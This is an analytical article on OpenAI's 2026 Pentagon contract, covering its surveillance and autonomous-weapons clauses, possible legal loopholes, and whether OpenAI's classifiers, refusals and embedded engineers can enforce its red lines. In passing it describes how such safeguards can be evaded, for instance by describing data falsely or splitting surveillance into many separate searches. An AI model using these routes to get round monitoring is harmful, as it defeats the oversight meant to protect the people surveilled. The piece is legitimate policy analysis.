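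OpenAI also announced that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use the company's services without a new agreement. If binding, this would exclude some of the agencies that buy Americans' data. But OpenAI published no contract language for it. Rozenshtein told The Intercept a real restriction would be written in the contract, not in a tweet. Carson did not believe the provision existed, because it would keep OpenAI's models out of urgent intelligence work on the war in Iran. Mulligan said she would want to work with the NSA if the right safeguards were in place.

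### One search under three wordings

Carson gave a hypothetical example that shows how much the wording matters. In it, the Pentagon has bought phone-location and travel records, and an analyst asks an AI model who visited a particular mosque in Tulsa, Oklahoma, and booked a trip to New York.

Anthropic's reported ban on using Claude with commercial data about Americans would rule out this search because of where the records came from, so nobody would have to decide whether the search counted as surveillance.

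Under OpenAI's February clause, a government lawyer could probably approve the search. The Pentagon bought the records on the open market, so they might not be "private". A search limited to one mosque and one destination is not "unconstrained". The clause also refers to directives that require a foreign intelligence purpose, but a suspected link to a foreign terrorist group could provide one.

The March clause makes approval harder, because most people would call the search surveillance of Americans through purchased data, which the clause appears to forbid. Carson then played an "evil" Pentagon general counsel to see how a lawyer might get around the clause. It cites FISA, so the lawyer could argue that "surveillance" has its technical meaning in that law, roughly the interception of communications, and that searching purchased records intercepts nothing. The lawyer could also argue that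 "tracking" and "monitoring" suggest following someone over time, and this is a single search.

The argument about FISA is weaker because FISA defines "electronic surveillance", while the March clause uses the ordinary word "surveillance" and expressly mentions purchased information. The argument about single searches is more troubling because it fits the text better. Under that reading, the clause would still forbid the Pentagon from using purchased data to follow a person's phone for weeks, so the mention of such data would still have some meaning. But an agency could learn nearly as much by running thousands of separate searches.

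Carson asked himself whether the Pentagon would read the clause this way and answered "Maybe". He thought intelligence work ultimately depends on officials acting in good faith, with proper oversight from Congress. He was harsher in his interview with The Intercept, saying he was "not confident in the language at all".

### Autonomous weapons and Directive 3000.09

The March amendment did not change the terms on weapons. The published clause prohibits the Pentagon from letting OpenAI's models direct autonomous weapons on their own where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The ban therefore applies only if another rule requires human control, and the only weapons policy the clause names is Directive 3000.09.

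Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the directive in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). It mainly requires that weapons be designed so the people who command or operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" to the use of force. CNAS, a Washington think tank, notes in its annotated edition (2023) that the Pentagon kept this phrase unchanged in the 2023 update and that it has been central to the US position at the United Nations. Human judgment is a looser standard than human control, because a commander can use judgment in deciding when and where to launch a weapon that then finds its own targets. The word "appropriate" also lets the Pentagon decide how much judgment is enough, much like the "as appropriate" that Anthropic's lawyers had called a loophole.

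Michael Horowitz, the official who presented the 2023 update, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. But it does require weapons to perform reliably under realistic conditions and their users to follow the law of war, according to the Department of Defense summary. Some autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before development and again before the military fields them, according to an official account on the DoD ManTech website.

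The directive's testing rules, which OpenAI's contract repeats, partly address Anthropic's complaint that current models are too unreliable. But the Pentagon decides whether a weapon has passed, a point made by Leo Gao, an OpenAI employee who publicly called the contract's limits "window dressing." The directive's official text also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms and anything that is not a weapon system, so it does not cover an AI agent that carries out a cyberattack on its own.

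Anthropic wanted to keep Claude out of fully autonomous weapons even where they are lawful, and OpenAI's clause does not set that limit for its own models. OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device itself, which its cloud-only deployment rules out, but that protection does not come from the clause.

OpenAI's third red line has the same weakness. The contract bars the models from taking over other high-stakes decisions only where the same authorities "require approval by a human decisionmaker". If no law or policy requires a person to approve a social credit score, the clause does not prevent a model from assigning one.

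### Whether the contract fixes today's rules in place

Rozenshtein objected that Hegseth could change the directive whenever he liked. OpenAI answers that the contract refers to the surveillance and weapons rules "as they exist today", so its models would have to meet the current standards even if the government later relaxed them. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, argued that citing a law with its date keeps the contract tied to that version.

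Parties to a contract can agree to follow the law as it stood on a particular date, but most of the published text does not seem to do this. Only the directive is cited with a date, January 25, 2023. The years in "National Security Act of 1947" and "FISA Act of 1978" are part of the laws' names. Congress has amended both laws many times, and OpenAI and the Pentagon presumably did not agree to follow the original 1978 text of FISA. "Applicable law" would normally mean the law in force when the Pentagon uses the model. Bullock concluded that the February excerpts did not preserve current law, and Jain found nothing in them to prevent later policy changes.

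The directive's date appears in the sentence about testing. The sentence before it, which contains the ban on directing weapons, refers to "Department policy" without a date. OpenAI could therefore have a fair claim to the 2023 testing rules and still lose any protection that depended on a policy requiring human control.

A clause elsewhere in the contract might settle the question. Tillipman says the public cannot judge how the freeze works without the full agreement, and Rozenshtein told The Intercept that OpenAI could clear up the confusion only by releasing it. Mulligan promised a fuller explanation of the terms but then told one critic on X, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you."

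The issue became more pressing on June 5, when Trump used a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, to order a revision of the directive. The memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to revise it and required annual reviews after that, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was concerned a rapid update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment over the use of force. A looser directive could change what the Pentagon may do with OpenAI's models on Bullock's reading, but not on OpenAI's.

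Congress could make the contract's wording matter less by putting limits on autonomous weapons into law. A Senate panel approved detailed rules in 2026, while the House Armed Services Committee's version required the Pentagon to update its own directive and gave the department more discretion. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called the draft legislation's passage through the full Congress uncertain.

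## Whether OpenAI's safeguards can be enforced

OpenAI relied on technical controls as well as contract wording to hold its red lines. In its February 28 post, the company called them "more enforceable" than Anthropic's because it would control how its models ran. A usage policy is a promise by the customer, and if an analyst on a classified network breaks it, the supplier may never find out. A technical control can prevent the breach. If the model refuses to search Americans' phone records, or a filter blocks the request, the search fails regardless of how the Pentagon's lawyers define "surveillance".

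Anthropic's position in court supports this argument. Its lack of control over deployed models helped it answer the charge that it might sabotage an operation, but also meant it had to rely heavily on the Pentagon's word. OpenAI said it would run its own safety stack, update the classifiers and "independently verify" that nobody crossed its red lines.

### OpenAI's other reasons for signing

OpenAI also said that the US military "absolutely needs" strong AI models because potential adversaries are building AI into their own systems. It said it had stayed out of classified work until then because its safeguards were not ready.

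OpenAI also wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the AI industry. Altman wrote in a memo before the deal that he hoped to "help de-escalate things" (Axios' *Sam Altman says OpenAI shares Anthropic's red lines in Pentagon fight* (2026)). OpenAI asked the government to try to settle with Anthropic. Connie LaRossa, OpenAI's US national security policy lead, said on March 4 that the company was working to get Anthropic's supply chain risk designation removed.

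Amodei did not believe this. In the staff message that leaked that day, he accused Altman of making it easier for the administration to punish Anthropic "by undercutting our public support", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO attacks OpenAI's Pentagon deal as "safety theater"*. The newsletter writer thezvi thought Altman was sincere but that the rushed deal had weakened Anthropic's position anyway. That reading seems fairer because OpenAI kept opposing a measure that removed a competitor, although it also had an interest in preventing a precedent that the Pentagon could later use against OpenAI.

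The safeguards were not meant to stop all surveillance. *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026) reported that staff heard at a February 27 meeting that foreign surveillance had been the hardest part of the deal for OpenAI's leaders. The leaders seemed to accept that national security officers "can't do their jobs" without it. A University of Oxford commentary noted that neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's agreement prohibits mass surveillance of foreign nationals.

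### Whether a cloud model can direct a weapon

OpenAI defends cloud-only deployment by arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons* explains that a weapon relying on a distant model stops working when it loses its connection, which an enemy can easily cut. Cloud-only deployment should therefore keep OpenAI's models out of a drone built to keep searching for targets after its radio link fails.

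Restricting the models to the cloud does much less about weapons that stay connected, which is why Anthropic had turned down a similar arrangement. The company concluded that the line between cloud and edge was "less a wall and more of a gradient", according to The Atlantic's source, whose account the Ukrainian news site Hvylya relayed. Drones can work through mesh networks, in which devices pass data to one another, and those networks can include cloud data centers. The military will want to keep its drones connected because a better connection gives them access to more powerful models.

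Hayden Field of The Verge, quoted in Transformer, argued that even if software on the drone makes the final decision to kill, most of the decisions leading up to it involve powerful algorithms in the cloud. A cloud model could analyze video, choose a vehicle and send its coordinates to a drone that needs only simple software to hit it. If nobody reviews the choice, the model and the drone together are a fully autonomous weapon.

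OpenAI does not discuss networked drones in its post. It writes only that autonomous weapons "would require edge deployment", and otherwise refers to its other safeguards. The contract's weapons clause applies only where another rule requires human control, so OpenAI would have to rely mostly on its safety stack and staff. Cloud deployment helps, because OpenAI can put classifiers in front of a model in a data center and keep updating them. It would lose much of that control over a copy installed on a drone.

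### What the safety stack can detect

OpenAI said it would not give the Pentagon models with the "guardrails off" or without safety training. Goldman reported that Altman told employees the government would not force OpenAI to make a model do a task it had refused. Trained refusals and classifiers could stop an obvious request, such as listing everyone whose phone was at a protest. Monitoring could also catch uses that the contract might miss. If an agency ran thousands of separate searches on Americans to avoid the words "tracking" and "monitoring", a reviewer could notice the pattern, provided OpenAI's staff could see the classified logs.

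Amodei told his staff that such methods were "maybe 20% real and 80% safety theater" in military use. He reasoned that a model often lacks the facts that determine whether a request is acceptable. A model asked to identify trucks in a video has no information on whether a person will check its answer before a missile launches. A model given a file of phone locations has no information on whether the file describes Americans or foreigners, or whether an agency bought it from a broker. Amodei added that users can often get around a refusal just by describing the data falsely.

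Anthropic's CEO said the next day that the message did not reflect his "careful or considered views" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic CEO apologizes for leaked memo calling OpenAI staff 'gullible'*). The percentages are a competitor's guess, but the technical argument is sound. OpenAI's published case does not explain how a classifier would get the missing facts. OpenAI's best answer is probably that its engineers and researchers would supply them.

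OpenAI also announced the deal before settling the details. On February 28 it said it was "confident" that the Pentagon could not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons. Four days later LaRossa said the terms of the safeguards were "still being negotiated". OpenAI and the Pentagon had set aside three months to work out open questions, including the technical safety mechanisms and specific deployments.

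### How much of this Anthropic already had

OpenAI contrasted its approach with that of other AI companies, which it said had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. Thezvi, who used public and private sources, disputes this description of Anthropic. By his account, Claude Gov had trained refusals and separate classifiers that could block a request or flag it for later review, and Anthropic engineers helped the Pentagon set up the system and could monitor queries. The D.C. Circuit opinion supports his claim about training. It describes how Anthropic trains Claude to respect values such as "individual privacy and political freedom" and disables some tasks, including making biological or nuclear weapons.

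Thezvi did not know whether Anthropic's contract guaranteed these safeguards or the Pentagon merely tolerated them. His account is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's evidence that it could not access a deployed model. Both could be true if Anthropic delivered the classifiers along with the model and its engineers saw queries only while working on the government's systems. In that case, OpenAI's arrangement would improve on Anthropic's by giving OpenAI a continuing right to run and change the safety stack, but OpenAI has not published the clause that grants this right.

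### Whether OpenAI may refuse a lawful request

The "all lawful purposes" clause could undermine the safety stack. According to thezvi, Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over that wording because they believed it would bar a supplier from building safeguards that refuse lawful requests. A customer that has bought the right to use a model for any lawful task can complain if the model is built to refuse some of those tasks. Thezvi cautioned that this reading might be wrong.

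OpenAI responds that it has "full discretion" over its safety stack. If the contract says so, a court could read that specific right as an exception to the general permission. The published permission also requires use to be consistent with "well-established safety and oversight protocols", which OpenAI could argue include its own. But the excerpts contain no promise to respect a refusal. In thezvi's view, OpenAI's only meaningful safeguards are the safety stack and its rights to choose which model to deliver and to withdraw it, and the public may never see the terms that govern them.

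The March 2 amendment strengthened OpenAI's position on surveillance. The contract now expressly bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, so a classifier that blocks it would be enforcing the contract. Thezvi thought this would let OpenAI build its own interpretation of the ban into the safety stack. The amendment added no similar term on weapons. If the Pentagon wanted a model to direct a weapon without human control, and the law allowed it, OpenAI would have to rely on its unpublished rights to justify refusing.

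Altman said that OpenAI should not decide what the law allows, but also that it would refuse an unconstitutional order even if the Pentagon considered it legal. On March 3, however, he told staff that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon used the technology, according to a CNBC report cited by The Intercept.

### Embedded engineers and the redacted oversight section

OpenAI promised to keep engineers and safety researchers with security clearances "in the loop." They could ask where a dataset came from or whether an officer reviews each target, which a classifier cannot do reliably. The Intercept doubted that OpenAI's experts could oversee an organization with over 2 million service members and nearly 800,000 civilian employees. That comparison is a little unfair, since they would only have to watch the use of OpenAI's system, but they would still need access to the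 relevant queries and someone with the power to act on their warnings. A former Pentagon official who had worked on military AI asked whether even a one-star general could report abuse of the system without Hegseth reassigning that officer.

In September 2026, The Intercept published more than 400 pages of contract papers, many of them heavily redacted, which it had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. They included the February 27 amendment for OpenAI's classified work. According to the site's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, the amendment provides for OpenAI engineers to help government employees set up and use the system. The engineers can work in "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

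The wording that The Intercept describes gives the engineers a support role but no stated power to stop a use. The government redacted the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, which might let OpenAI's staff inspect and block uses or might leave oversight entirely to the Pentagon. The documents released for Google and xAI have no such section, but that does not show that OpenAI got better terms, because The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified deployment contracts.

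OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans told The Intercept that the signed agreement reflects all three of the company's red lines. Outsiders cannot check how it does so because of the redactions.

### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

Another document in the release, numbered P00003, appeared to contradict OpenAI's account of its safeguards. It was an updated version of the 2025 prototype contract and listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among what OpenAI would deliver, defining them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". The Intercept also obtained a paper, signed by OpenAI and the government on February 6, in which OpenAI agreed to an expanded version of the contract, also numbered P00003.

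Evans said OpenAI had never agreed to the wording. He said the document was an earlier Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the wording after OpenAI rejected it. Pentagon spokesperson Jacob Bliss said the wording was not in any active contract with OpenAI.

The government's handling of the document made these denials harder to assess. The Intercept asked only for final, signed contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon first confirmed that the document was the signed version, but hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, told the reporters to disregard that. Days later the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised to provide the "correct document" later. TechRadar was still describing the language as disputed on September 13 (Udinmwen (2026), in *Pentagon wanted an OpenAI system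 with fewer refusals*). No corrected version appears to have become public by early December.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI safety engineer, said the phrase likely meant "little or no safeguards". It could also mean that OpenAI would remove only the refusals that block normal military tasks and keep the ones that protect its red lines. The consumer version of ChatGPT, for example, refuses to help prioritize targets for drone strikes, so any model built for the Pentagon would have to refuse less often. But the document's definition, as The Intercept quotes it, makes no exception for red lines.

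Even if Evans is right, the Pentagon asked for a model that would rarely refuse, and OpenAI had to negotiate to get that wording removed. The February 27 amendment still has a heading for the testing and refinement of "OpenAI Mission Models", but all the text under it is redacted.

### What happens if OpenAI tries to leave

OpenAI says it could terminate the agreement if the Pentagon violated the terms, "as with any contract". The threat of losing a model that troops rely on might deter the Pentagon. But to terminate on those grounds, OpenAI would have to discover a violation on classified systems and show that it was one. A use that OpenAI found abhorrent but the contract permitted would not count as a violation.

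The June presidential memo adds another obstacle, since OpenAI would need the government's approval to disable or degrade a model that troops depend on. That could delay OpenAI's withdrawal, and the government might count a stricter classifier as degrading the model. OpenAI promised in February, before this rule existed, to keep updating its classifiers.

Judge Henderson, dissenting from the D.C. Circuit's September ruling against Anthropic, warned that the company expected to replace Anthropic would have to accept the defense secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). The majority had held that a supplier can "manipulate" its product by openly restricting it, even with good intentions. When Anthropic objected that it had no remote "kill switch",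 the majority answered that Anthropic shapes Claude's behavior each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot keep using old models forever.

On that reasoning, OpenAI's safeguards could count against it, because the more control it actually has, the more closely it fits the majority's definition of a supply chain risk. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests, and it says it can also change the classifiers while the Pentagon is using the system.

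The Pentagon has no obvious reason to designate OpenAI now. OpenAI accepted the term that Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon, by OpenAI's account, agreed to the safety stack. The defense secretary would also have to justify a designation in writing. The risk would arise if OpenAI's system refused something the Pentagon badly wanted. The Pentagon's May deals with other AI companies would then weaken OpenAI's bargaining position by making it easier to replace, but they would also make it harder to argue that one company's refusal endangers national security.

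Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California would give OpenAI only limited protection. Her finding of retaliation could help a company that the government punished for public criticism, but her ruling does not cover designations under the 2018 law.

In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic makes an argument similar to Henderson's, that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). If the full court adopted Henderson's reading of the law, OpenAI could still lose its contract for refusing a request, but it would have much less reason to fear that the Pentagon would also bar its models from other contractors' military work.
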